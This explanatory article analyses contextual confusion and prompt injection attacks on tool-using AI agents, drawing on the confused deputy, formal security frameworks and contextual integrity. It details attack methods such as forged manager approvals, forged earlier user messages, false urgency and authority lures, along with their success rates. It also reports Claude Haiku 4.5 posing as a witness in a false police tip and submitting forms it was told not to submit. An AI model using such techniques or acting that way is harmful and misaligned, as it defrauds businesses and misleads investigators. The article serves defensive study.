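# Contextual confusion attacks on tool-using AI agents

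## Tool-using agents, permissions and the confused deputy

A contextual confusion attack misleads an AI agent about its situation, so that it performs a permitted operation at the wrong time, on the wrong data, for the wrong person or for the wrong purpose. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a flaw in the permission system, because the agent already has the permission.

The agents at risk are language models that act by calling software functions, such as functions that send emails or pay refunds. "AI agent" has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) offers a working definition: a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. The weakness is much older than language models. The programmer Norm Hardy encountered it in a compiler in the 1970s and named it the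 confused deputy.

### How an agent acts

A hypothetical mail-order shop sells kitchen equipment and runs a support agent that may look up orders, read customer records, send email and issue refunds, using a separate tool for each. Employees give the agent tasks, usually to settle a complaint, and it receives customers' emails as material to read. The refund tool takes an order number and an amount, and returns the money to the card used for the purchase.

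The language model inside the agent produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a structured request, ordinary software runs the operation, and the result goes back to the model. Suppose Ana, a customer, has returned a leaking coffee machine and wants her €180 back.

1. An employee tells the agent to settle Ana's complaint. The software sends the model this task, Ana's email and a description of each tool.
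2. The model replies with a tool call, a request to run one function with particular arguments. Here it asks to look up order 5512.
3. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text the model reads, its input.
4. The longer input now shows that Ana paid €180 and that the warehouse received the machine on Tuesday. The model proposes a refund of €180 on order 5512.
5. The software pays the refund and adds the confirmation to the input. The model writes a closing message instead of another tool call, and the loop ends.

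A real task can repeat this loop hundreds of times. In Ana's case, the model has only the accumulating text to work from. It receives a description of the refund tool but not its code, and its only information about the warehouse is one line in an order record.

The text also persists. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent builds each new input by appending the latest tool output to the end of the previous input. Later turns of the conversation also include the earlier messages and tool calls, until the input grows too long and the software replaces it with a condensed version. So a false sentence that arrives in an email at the first step is still there when the model makes a decision about money at the fourth or fortieth step.

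### What access control checks

Before a refund goes out, some part of the shop's system checks whether the agent may issue refunds. This is access control, and its standard question is whether a given program may perform a given operation on a given object. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish it from authentication, which establishes who is making the request, and authorisation, which decides whether the rules allow the request. Access control is the mechanism that expresses and enforces those rules.

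The textbook picture of the machinery is a table, the access matrix, with a row for every person or program and a column for every resource. The shop's might look like this:

| | Orders | Customer records | Outgoing email | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | read | read | send | issue |
| Warehouse program | read, update | none | none | none |
| Bookkeeper | read | none | send | issue |

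The refund to Ana is allowed because the agent's row has "issue" in the last column. In a variant of this case, Ana still has the coffee machine, but she falsely claims in her email that the warehouse took it back yesterday and that the order record is slow to update. The model treats this as true and proposes a refund of €180 on order 5512.

That is the same call, character for character, and it passes the same check, so the shop loses the money and the machine. The check works exactly as the shop configured it, but the context has changed. Context means everything that decides whether an action is appropriate: who asked, for what task, what has happened so far, whose data is involved and when. The check can't account for this change because the table has no cell for whether a parcel has arrived.

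OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a human support worker, who could fall for the same email. A support worker who can grant refunds deals all day with people who may have reasons to mislead, and a sensible employer expects some of them to succeed. OpenAI concludes that the agent, like the worker, needs outside limits on the damage one successful deception can do.

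Widely used permission schemes leave out more than the state of the warehouse. OAuth, the common standard for letting one online service act for a person on another, expresses permissions as "scopes". As Surapani and colleagues point out, a scope such as email.send doesn't specify the task or the recipient. It allows an agent to email Ana about her refund, but also to send her home address to a stranger.

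The toolkits developers use to build agents often check even less. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit to see how they handle a model's tool calls. All three limit which tools the model can reach, but none, by default, checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if they fail. LlamaIndex's central code, for example, confirms that a tool with the requested name exists, then runs it with whatever arguments the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of allowed actions and a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards the model's choice of amount and customer.

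Mellafe Zuvic also fed LangChain a fixed call of the kind a misled model might produce. The call redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's default code carried it out against a mock payment system. Developers can add the missing check themselves, and the audit covers only public code, so Stripe's own servers may run further checks. Even so, if a developer exposes a refund tool and relies on the defaults, the model's output determines who gets paid.

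Checking values would stop the redirected payouts, because the attacker's account is not on the merchant's list. Ana's refund is harder to stop this way, because the order exists, the amount is right and the money goes to the right card.

### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier. He worked with the systems of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered customers a compiler, which turns source code into something the machine can run, and kept it in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

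Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language its customers used, so its staff altered the compiler to collect statistics and write them to a file named STAT in SYSX. Ordinary users could not write to that directory, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own home directory.

The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler then requested write access to BILL from the operating system. The operating system found that the compiler had its license and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

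Every permission check had passed. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

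According to Hardy, the code for debugging output was correct until the day the staff granted the compiler its license, which was meant for a different part of the program. He traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its license, with no way to specify which one the operating system should apply to a given file.

Tymshare patched this with a system call that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could now ask to open BILL on the user's authority alone, and the request would properly fail. The patch later proved inadequate because some applications needed more than two hats, and programs also held authority over things other than files.

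### Ambient authority and capabilities

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) gave the name "ambient authority" to the property that made the accident possible. Authority is ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where whether a door opens depends on who is standing in front of it. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

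Under such a scheme, a program receives the name of a resource separately from the right to use it. In Hardy's story, the user supplied the name BILL and the license gave the compiler the right to write there, and neither was dangerous until the compiler combined them.

A capability is a reference that a program cannot forge, and it both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds one capability, for the statistics file, and uses it when it writes statistics. For the debugging output, the user hands over a capability instead of a name. A user with no right to write to BILL has no capability for BILL to hand over, so the attack cannot start. Modern Unix can approximate this. In a set of University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes only that open file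 to the compiler.

Miller and colleagues note that capabilities make it possible to write a deputy that avoids confusion but do not guarantee it. The program must also keep track of what each capability is for. If it instead tries each one in turn until a request succeeds, it is as open to confusion as the compiler was.

Capabilities would partly protect the shop. Suppose each complaint reaches the agent with a capability to refund only the order in question. A customer then can't get the agent to refund somebody else's order. But Ana is asking about her own order, and the agent properly holds the capability to refund it. Unlike Hardy's user, who pointed the compiler at the wrong file, she points the agent at the right order and lies about the parcel.

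### Why a language model is a harder case

Attackers can mislead an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's input to change what it does. The attacker can type the text to the system as a user (direct injection) or leave it in an email, web page or document that the agent will later read (indirect injection). The text may be an order to the model or, as in Ana's email, a plausible lie of the kind con artists tell people.

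The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C argues that the comparison is misleading in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database never treats a user's text as a command. They work because a database already handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can label parts of the input, and Bolin describes roles that indicate how much weight each part should carry, but current models do not enforce a boundary between those parts.

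David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler wrote statistics in one part of its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer with a better operating system could attach the right authority to each. The shop's model instead reads the employee's task, the order record and Ana's email as one continuous text and produces a single proposal to pay €180. David C thinks this flaw may never be completely fixed, and that designers should work on reducing the likelihood of confusion and the damage it does. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

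Writers on agents differ in how broadly they define the confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases where the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user is not, such as when an employee asks the agent for everybody's salaries and gets them from a database closed to that employee. Ana's refund does not meet that definition, because the shop employee who set the task is allowed to issue refunds. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines it more broadly, as an agent with legitimate authority that injected content steers toward an attacker's goal. The broader definition suits this subject better, because Ana has no authority to issue refunds and uses her email to get the agent to use its authority for her.

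### Least privilege

The classic advice for limiting such damage is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its current task needs. The standard source is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Tymshare's license broke this rule by giving the compiler access to a whole directory when it needed only one file, STAT. A license for that file alone would have protected the billing records.

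It would not have removed the confusion. A user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and wiped out the statistics, and Hardy warns that any fix attempted without capabilities must protect STAT too. Miller and colleagues make the same point with a simplified version of the story, in which the compiler has write access to BILL because recording bills is part of its job. The accident still happens, because the compiler uses its legitimate access for the wrong purpose.

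It is also hard to define least privilege for an agent. A phone app's developer knows in advance what the app does and can request matching permissions, but an agent's task isn't known until the user states it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) gives the example of a browser agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, and by then the agent's input contains text from strangers that should not influence the new permissions.

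The Frontier Model Forum lists "adaptive least privilege" as an open research question. Under this approach, a system grants a permission when a task requires it and withdraws it straight afterwards. The Forum expects this to be less convenient, particularly for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox.

The shop could readily apply the idea to much of what its agent does. An agent answering a question about delivery times doesn't need the refund tool, and without it, a false claim about a return couldn't lead to a refund. For Ana's complaint, though, the smallest workable set of permissions still includes a refund of €180 on order 5512, because that is the correct outcome if she has sent the machine back.

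## Deciding whether a permitted action is an attack

Because the same refund call can be right or wrong depending on where Ana's coffee machine is, a definition of the attack has to refer to the circumstances around the call. A working definition has three conditions:

1. The agent has permission to perform the operation.
2. The context makes the operation harmful to the user, to the agent's owner or to somebody else.
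3. An attacker caused the agent to misjudge that context.

Ana's false email meets all three conditions. If she had got the agent to use a tool that the shop had barred it from using, the first condition would fail, and the problem would be an ordinary flaw in the shop's permission system. If she had lied only about the day she posted the machine, and the shop owed her the money anyway, the second would fail. The third condition separates attacks from accidents and is the hardest to establish.

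The second condition matters because the content of an action is little guide to whether it is an attack. For *Position*, by Siu, He and colleagues (2026), one member of the team looked for an honest reason to request each of 45 attack tasks and found a plausible one every time. The tasks came from AgentDojo and WASP, two collections of simulated jobs that researchers use to test agents against prompt injection. For example, a customer with a daily transfer limit might move a $30,000 down payment in instalments of less than $10,000, even though this looks like an attempt to avoid notice. A rule against the action itself would therefore sometimes stop an honest customer, though the exercise doesn't show how common the innocent cases are, and a bank could still reasonably query such a transfer.

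### Neighbouring terms

"Contextual confusion attack" is not a standard term. Researchers use other names for much the same attacks, and some similar names refer to different problems.

The most closely related concept is "authority confusion", which *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) defines as an agent treating attacker-influenced content as sufficient justification for an action with side effects. Documents and tool results may inform the agent's reasoning, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise the action. For example, if an attacker's document describes an outside web address as an "audit" endpoint, that description does not authorise the agent to send reports there.

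Qin and colleagues distinguish this from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content it should refuse. Harmful content is comparatively easy to recognise, whereas each step of an attack on an agent may look like routine work. They also distinguish it from a failure of provenance, the record of where information came from. A valid email address in a genuine document can still belong to someone the user never meant to contact.

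Ana's refund fits this definition only under some shop policies. She doesn't claim to authorise anything in her email. The employee's instruction to settle the complaint already covers a refund for a returned machine, and Ana supplies the missing fact by saying she returned it. If the shop's policy requires a warehouse scan before any refund, the agent has accepted her word in place of the scan, which is authority confusion. If the policy only requires the agent to refund returned goods, her email has informed the agent's reasoning, which Qin and colleagues allow, but the information was false. The working definition covers both cases.

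Developers also use "context confusion" to mean superfluous text that lowers the quality of a model's answer, as the blogger dbreunig does in *Adding an Spurious Phrase Makes Models Fail 3x More Often*. The post's main example is CatAttack, a set of irrelevant phrases that a team generated to make models answer test questions incorrectly. The team found 574 altered questions that DeepSeek V3 got wrong, and 114 of the alterations also worked on the stronger DeepSeek R1. Some phrases made wrong answers up to three times as frequent. The most successful was a question about whether the answer might be around 175.

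Those phrases don't change the correct answer, and the model takes no action. Ana's sentence about the warehouse is highly relevant, and if it were true, the refund would be right.

Attackers can also forge part of the conversation. *Context Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) describes user messages containing fabricated context that the model fails to distinguish from real context. The attacks reached success rates of up to 97% on models of that period, including ChatGPT and Llama-2. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) investigates the cause by measuring how strongly a model's internal state marks a passage as its own reasoning or as text from the user. Forged reasoning placed in a user's message scored 3.2% as user text and 79.1% as reasoning, higher than the 67.7% scored by the model's genuine reasoning. When the researchers removed the characteristic style from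 the forgeries, the score as user text rose to 62.9%, and the attacks seldom succeeded.

Both works study attempts to obtain forbidden answers, and these attempts do not meet the first condition. An attacker could still use the technique in a contextual confusion attack. For example, a forged message in which the employee appears to approve Ana's refund would lead the agent to issue the refund, which it is allowed to do.

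### The execution context and four properties

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* turns "context" into something a check could, in principle, use. At each step the execution context is a tuple, an ordered list of six items:

C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G)

- p is the user's prompt, here "settle Ana's complaint".
- Tr is the trajectory, meaning the agent's actions so far and what came back from each. It includes the lookup of order 5512 and its result.
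- M is the memory that persists between tasks, such as the shop's standing instructions and notes on earlier cases.
- E is the state of the environment, including what the warehouse holds and what the order database shows.
- S is the set of sources that the system has authenticated. The employee has logged in and belongs to it. Ana's email does not.
- G is a graph of permissions, which specifies who or what may reach which resources.

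The framework's test relies on five oracles, which are ideal functions that always return the right answer. They specify what information a real check would need. H_p extracts the objective, o, from the user's prompt. H_Tr returns 1 if the trajectory serves that objective and 0 if it does not, and H_a does the same for the proposed action, a. The function I identifies which inputs acted as instructions for the action. L traces an input back to its sources.

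An action is secure if and only if four properties hold together:

1. Task alignment: o is an objective the agent may pursue, and H_Tr(Tr, o) = 1.
2. Action alignment: H_a(a, Tr, o) = 1.
3. Source authorisation: every source of every input that acted as an instruction is in S, or H_a(a, Tr, o) = 1.
4. Data isolation: G permits the flow from every source of the data in the call to every destination.

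The framework's running example is a cooking assistant. If the user asks for a recipe and its ingredients and the assistant starts shopping for a pan, the trajectory no longer serves the user's objective, so task alignment fails. If the assistant keeps to recipes but consults the user's medical records while doing so, action alignment fails for that one step. Siu and colleagues illustrate a failure of data isolation with a legal research agent that learns a sealed witness's identity on Monday and reveals it on Friday to a lawyer on another case, who sees only a helpful answer.

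The second half of the third property is meant to let a user tell an agent to follow a recipe from a website, even though the website is not an authenticated source. But it also means that any action that satisfies the second property automatically satisfies the third, so source authorisation never changes the verdict.

This conflicts with an example in the same paper, in which a recipe page contains an instruction for the cooking assistant to pay with a particular card. The purchase serves the dinner order, so action alignment holds and the formula would allow it. The paper nevertheless calls it a violation because only the user should choose the card. The later position paper by Siu and colleagues states source authorisation without the exception, so an agent violates it by acting on a command from a source that its deployer has not authorised.

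### Why no one can run the test exactly

The framework's main limit is that no one can implement its oracle functions perfectly. Finding which inputs caused an action is an unsolved problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Existing methods examine the model's attention or estimate each input's influence, and they give coarse approximations. Tracing information back to its source is difficult because information mixes as it passes through a neural network. A second language model can judge whether an action serves the objective, but an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

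Developers could ask the agent which instructions it followed, but they would have to verify that its account was accurate and not a justification it produced afterwards.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* counts an input as an instruction if it caused an action. Ana's statement that the warehouse has the machine would therefore count, although it is not phrased as a command. This makes sense for security, since a false statement can lead an agent to send money as effectively as a command can. But the definition requires a yes-or-no answer even though an input can be only partly responsible for an action. The agent proposed the refund because of the employee's task, the order record and Ana's email together.

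There is no proof that the framework's four properties are sufficient. The supporting evidence is a review of 87 papers, in which every documented attack violated at least one of the properties. A new kind of attack might require a fifth property.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, contextual integrity, offers another way to classify these cases. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its setting. Five parameters describe each norm: the sender, the receiver, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition that authorises the flow). For example, a shop may give Ana's home address to a courier to deliver her order. Giving it to a curious neighbour would be inappropriate, even though the address is no more secret than before.

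*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the theory from disclosing information to performing actions. It models an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whatever the action affects.

| Parameter | In a flow of information | In an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | who initiates the flow | who originated the request |
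| Receiver | who obtains the information | who or what receives the result |
| Subject | whose information it is | whose data or interests are at stake |
| Information type | what kind of information it is | what action or transfer the request involves |
| Transmission principle | what condition authorises the flow | what the user has delegated, and within what limits |

The agent must first identify the parameters and then decide whether the action is legitimate, including whether it serves the user's interests and protects third parties. An attacker can interfere with the first step by supplying a false value for a parameter, or with the second by making a misleading argument about what the norms require.

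Many familiar attacks give the agent false information that would make the action appropriate if it were true. Text that imitates a system message gives a false sender, and a false claim of prior approval gives a false transmission principle. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The danger depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignored every such statement would also ignore genuine approvals, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base an informal impossibility argument on this trade-off.

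### Six variants of the support-agent case

The table below gives the main failure in each of six cases. The first five are attacks in which the shop's agent goes wrong without exceeding its permissions. The sixth is a real mistake by a different agent, with no known attacker.

| What is wrong | What happens | Property that fails | Parameter at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Ana's email contains a forged note in which the shop's manager approves a refund without a return. The agent pays. | source authorisation | sender, and through it the transmission principle |
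| Data | Ana claims that the shop filed her order under Ben's name. The agent reads Ben's record and sends her his details. | data isolation | subject |
| Recipient | An outsider's email gives a false new address for the courier's claims desk. The agent sends Ana's details there. | data isolation | receiver |
| Time | Ana claims that the machine came back yesterday. The agent pays while she still has it. | undecided | transmission principle |
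| Purpose | An employee asks only for a summary of complaints. One email claims that this includes settling them, and the agent refunds its writer. | source authorisation, with action or task alignment | transmission principle |
| No attacker | An agent completing example tasks sends the police a false tip. | undecided | legitimacy, more than any single parameter |

The two schemes agree most closely on Ben's details and the false claims desk. Data isolation fails in both cases because G contains no permission for the flow. Contextual integrity is more specific, since it distinguishes the wrong customer's data in Ben's case from the wrong recipient in the claims desk case.

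The manager's note shows the inconsistency in the third property. The agent's objective is to settle the complaint, and a refund would settle it, so the payment may satisfy the formula. The payment-card example supports the opposite conclusion, because someone without authority has made a choice reserved for somebody else. So does the position paper, in which Siu and colleagues describe a help-desk agent that finds a log entry from a spoofed sender. The entry states that a user named Bob is a verified administrator and should receive more privileges, and source authorisation fails as soon as the agent treats it as authoritative. Contextual integrity leads directly to the same conclusion about the manager's note, since the true sender of the approval is Ana.

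In the summary example, whether the refund fails action alignment depends on which objective the check uses. In the March framework, H_a compares each action with the objective in the user's original prompt. Paying a refund doesn't help to summarise complaints, so action alignment fails. The July position paper compares the action with the objective the agent is currently pursuing. If the email has persuaded the agent that its job is now to settle complaints, the refund helps and action alignment passes. Task alignment fails instead, because no authorised person changed the objective. Both versions detect a violation, but two auditors using different versions could classify the same incident differently.

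Contextual integrity has no separate parameter for purpose, so the payment falls under the transmission principle because it exceeds what the employee delegated. The early refund also falls under this principle, because the shop authorises payment only once the machine has come back. An auditor who recorded only "transmission principle" would not distinguish a permission used too soon from one used for the wrong job.

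The early refund is also the hardest case for the four properties. The execution context includes the decisive fact, because the state of the warehouse is part of E, but none of the five oracle functions takes E as an argument. H_a receives the action, the trajectory and the objective, and in that trajectory Ana's claim looks like any other information. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* describes a similar case, in which a tampered tool returns a false confirmation and the agent reasons from a false view of the world, and treats it as a failure of task alignment. By analogy, Ana's lie would also be a failure of task alignment, but a check would still need data from the warehouse to detect it.

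### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), its task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It posed as a possible witness and wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

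Anthropic instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The website also accepted the form. On the most natural reading, the agent had permission to submit it, and the setting made the submission harmful because investigators use such tips in real homicide cases.

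The police found the tip marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police objected to the delay between 28 September, when Anthropic discovered the tip, and 7 October, when it told them.

No one appears to have misled the model. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude seemed to be creating example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though further analysis might change that view. On present evidence, the tip meets the first two conditions but not the third, so it is not a contextual confusion attack.

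The four properties do not clearly settle whether this case is an attack. The task came from Anthropic's own evaluation, and the tip disclosed no private record, so source authorisation and data isolation seem to hold. Action alignment depends on how literally one takes "performing example tasks". A literal judge would accept a completed form as an example task, but a more sensible one would conclude that a demonstration does not require a false statement to the police, and would record a misuse of a legitimate capability.

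Contextual integrity makes the fault easier to describe. A tip line exists to receive information from people who have some, and the police complained that the model had presented an invention as information from such a person. Extending the framework to actions still leaves some doubt, because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian equate the transmission principle with what the user delegated, and Anthropic's instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The violation appears at the second stage, because the model failed to protect the interests of the victim's family and the investigators.

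In a separate incident in the same Anthropic report, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. This misjudgment also involved no attacker, but this time the instructions forbade the action, so the incident fails the first condition as well.

### Establishing that there was an attacker

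Neither scheme requires an attacker. The four properties also cover an agent that drifts from its task by itself, and contextual integrity applies equally to honest errors and fraud. To apply the third condition, an investigator must find out which text influenced the agent, who wrote it and whether the writer meant to mislead. The oracle function *I* would identify only the text.

Suppose Ana did post the machine, but it was lost on the way and the courier's tracking page wrongly shows it as delivered. She writes the same email in good faith, and the agent pays the same €180. The tuple's record of prompts, actions and replies could be identical to the fraud's. The shop would learn the difference only from the courier or from Ana.

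Some defences don't need to distinguish an attack from a mistake when the agent acts. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that intercepts an agent's attempts to disclose private data and asks the user about any disclosure they have not already decided on. It does this whether an attacker has misled the model or the model has made its own mistake. The cause matters more to whoever estimates the risk afterwards. Genuine lost-parcel cases arise at roughly the rate couriers lose parcels, but a customer who has obtained one refund with a false email can send another the next day, and can change the wording if an attempt fails.

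## How false claims lead an agent to the wrong action

Social engineering means getting someone to act against their own interests by deceiving them about the situation. An attacker does this to an agent by making a false claim that, if true, would make the action right, as Ana does when she writes that the warehouse has the coffee machine.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that a more capable model would not necessarily help when the agent can't check the claim. In one possible state of the world, Ana has returned the machine and the order record is slow to update. In another, she still has it. She sends the same email in both, and the order record shows no return in either. Since the agent receives identical information, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both states, whatever policy it follows. Its chance of paying the fraudulent claim is p and its chance of refusing the honest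 one is 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1, and at least one is 50% or more.

The theorem applies only when the agent receives the same information in both states. If a reliable warehouse scan reaches the agent, it can tell the two states apart and act correctly in both. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that every deployment contains such a pair of states, but they expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

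### False identity

A false identity misleads the agent about who is asking. Refunding Ana without the machine being returned would be right if the shop's manager had approved it, so Ana gains by making her own words look like the manager's.

A service that identifies itself truthfully can still mislead an agent. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) describes a research service that correctly identifies itself as registered, then claims that registration entitles it to approve a publication. Verifying a service's identity doesn't establish that its claims are true or that the user has permitted what it asks for.

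In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how often such claims work on agents that operate a web browser. They built 500 tasks in five everyday settings, including online shopping and surveys, and put a lure on each page. The lures pushed the agent to grant a permission, download a file, or disclose personal or financial details. They ran the tasks on five agent frameworks (the software around the model), all using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and 75.8% when the lure appeared to come from a trusted party such as a government agency or a known contact.

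To test whether the apparent authority mattered, the team deleted words such as "official" and "bank" from those pages and changed nothing else. The attacks' average success rate fell by 14.3%, with the largest fall, 30.8%, in the Agent-E framework. In one task, Agent-E had logged compliance with government regulations as the reason for its action. After the deletion, it logged instead that it should not disclose personal information.

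Boots found no effect of claimed authority, but the experiment could hardly have detected one because the recipient's compliance rates were either 0% or 100%. In 1,260 episodes, copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, worked together on two fictional briefing jobs, and one copy was assigned to mislead another. When the deceiver asked the recipient to mark an unsupported figure as verified, the recipient never complied, whether or not the deceiver claimed an official role. When the deceiver asked for a release that the user had not approved, the recipient tried to make it in all 60 cases, again with or without the claim.

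### False approval

An attacker who falsely claims approval can write under their own name. For example, Ana might say that the manager has already agreed to the refund. The agent then has to decide whether that is true.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how much an attacker gains by rewriting such false claims until they work. Their target was an email assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could send email. In each of 150 scenarios, the user asked only for something like a summary of the inbox, so any email the assistant sent was unauthorised.

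The attacker, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the assistant's standing instructions and was not allowed to give direct commands or use the stock phrases of prompt injection. After each attempt, a judge model scored the assistant's response and reported whether it had treated the claimed approval as the user's own words or as the sender's assertion. The attacker then revised its email. Each scenario allowed three independent streams of up to 15 attempts, and one unauthorised email in any stream counted as a success.

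The attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The emails the team started from, which made similar claims without this optimisation, succeeded in 0.67%.

The number of attempts explains only part of that gap. If each of 45 attempts had an independent 0.67% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 26% of scenarios (1 − (1 − 0.0067)^45). The attacker's first email also worked in 61.4% of cases, but the attacker's instructions already explained which sources of approval the assistant trusted most.

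The most common successful strategy was to forge earlier messages from the user. In one scenario, the assistant read an unoptimised email, recognised the approval in it as a third party's claim and flagged the email as a prompt injection. When a later version presented the approval as an earlier message from the user, the assistant said the user had "explicitly stated" it. The model could distinguish a user's permission from a third party's claim of that permission, but it had no way to verify who had written the text it was reading.

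The best emails also worked, unchanged, on models they were not written for. They succeeded 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. Few real attackers would get such detailed feedback from their target, but transfer between models means they could instead practise on a model they control and send the shop only the finished email.

Approval can also be real but narrower than the attacker suggests. Boots tested this by having the recipient agree to prepare a brief and obtain a separate review of it. The deceiver later asked for the brief to be released externally, which the user had not approved. Both versions of the experiment included the same agreement and request, but in one the deceiver also cited the agreement to justify the release. With this appeal, unauthorised requests rose from 26 of 60 cases (43.3%) to 58 of 60 (96.7%). The appeal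 turned a safe outcome into an unauthorised request in 32 matched pairs, and no pair showed the reverse.

The recipients' factual conclusions remained correct, so a reviewer who checked only the finished brief would have found nothing wrong. Software outside the model blocked every unauthorised release, so the figures count attempts rather than completed actions. They also come from one small model and a narrow set of prompts. Boots notes that the appeal may have worked by making the request seem more relevant or more like an instruction, rather than through anything like a human sense of obligation.

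### False urgency and social proof

Some claims change the apparent consequences of acting or refusing, without asserting any permission. Ana might say that she faces a bank charge tonight unless the refund arrives (urgency), or that the shop has already paid everyone else who bought the same faulty model (social proof). Either claim, if true, could be a good reason for an employee to pay before the machine arrives.

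Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried to isolate this kind of persuasion in a separate version of their experiment. They limited the attacker to arguments about values, such as the harm that inaction might cause the user, and told it not to fabricate quotations or claim prior agreement. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2.

That figure probably overstates the power of argument alone. The attacker did not reliably follow its constraints, and some of the successful emails still claimed that the user had agreed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore treat the result as qualitative. Arguments are also hard to separate from false claims in principle, because an argument that everybody else has already complied depends on a factual claim that may be false.

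Wu and colleagues compared urgency and social proof directly with other lures. The table gives each lure's average success rate across their five frameworks, along with the frameworks least and most vulnerable to it.

| Lure | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step that seems to belong to the task | 76.0% | 73% (Browser Use) | 79% (LiteWebAgent) |
| Trusted identity | 75.8% | 68% (SeeAct) | 85% (Agent-E) |
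| Promised reward | 69.8% | 54% (Browser Use) | 78% (Skyvern-AI) |
| Social proof | 65.2% | 60% (Browser Use) | 73% (LiteWebAgent) |
| Urgency | 62.6% | 43% (Skyvern-AI) | 83% (Browser Use) |

Urgency was the least effective lure on average, but the most effective against Browser Use. Since all five frameworks used the same model, the differences between them must come largely from the surrounding software and its instructions. A defender can't assume that a ranking of lures measured on one agent will hold for another.

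### False purpose

An attacker who uses a false purpose presents a harmful action as part of the user's task. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize customer complaints, and one customer's email convinces the agent that the task includes issuing a refund.

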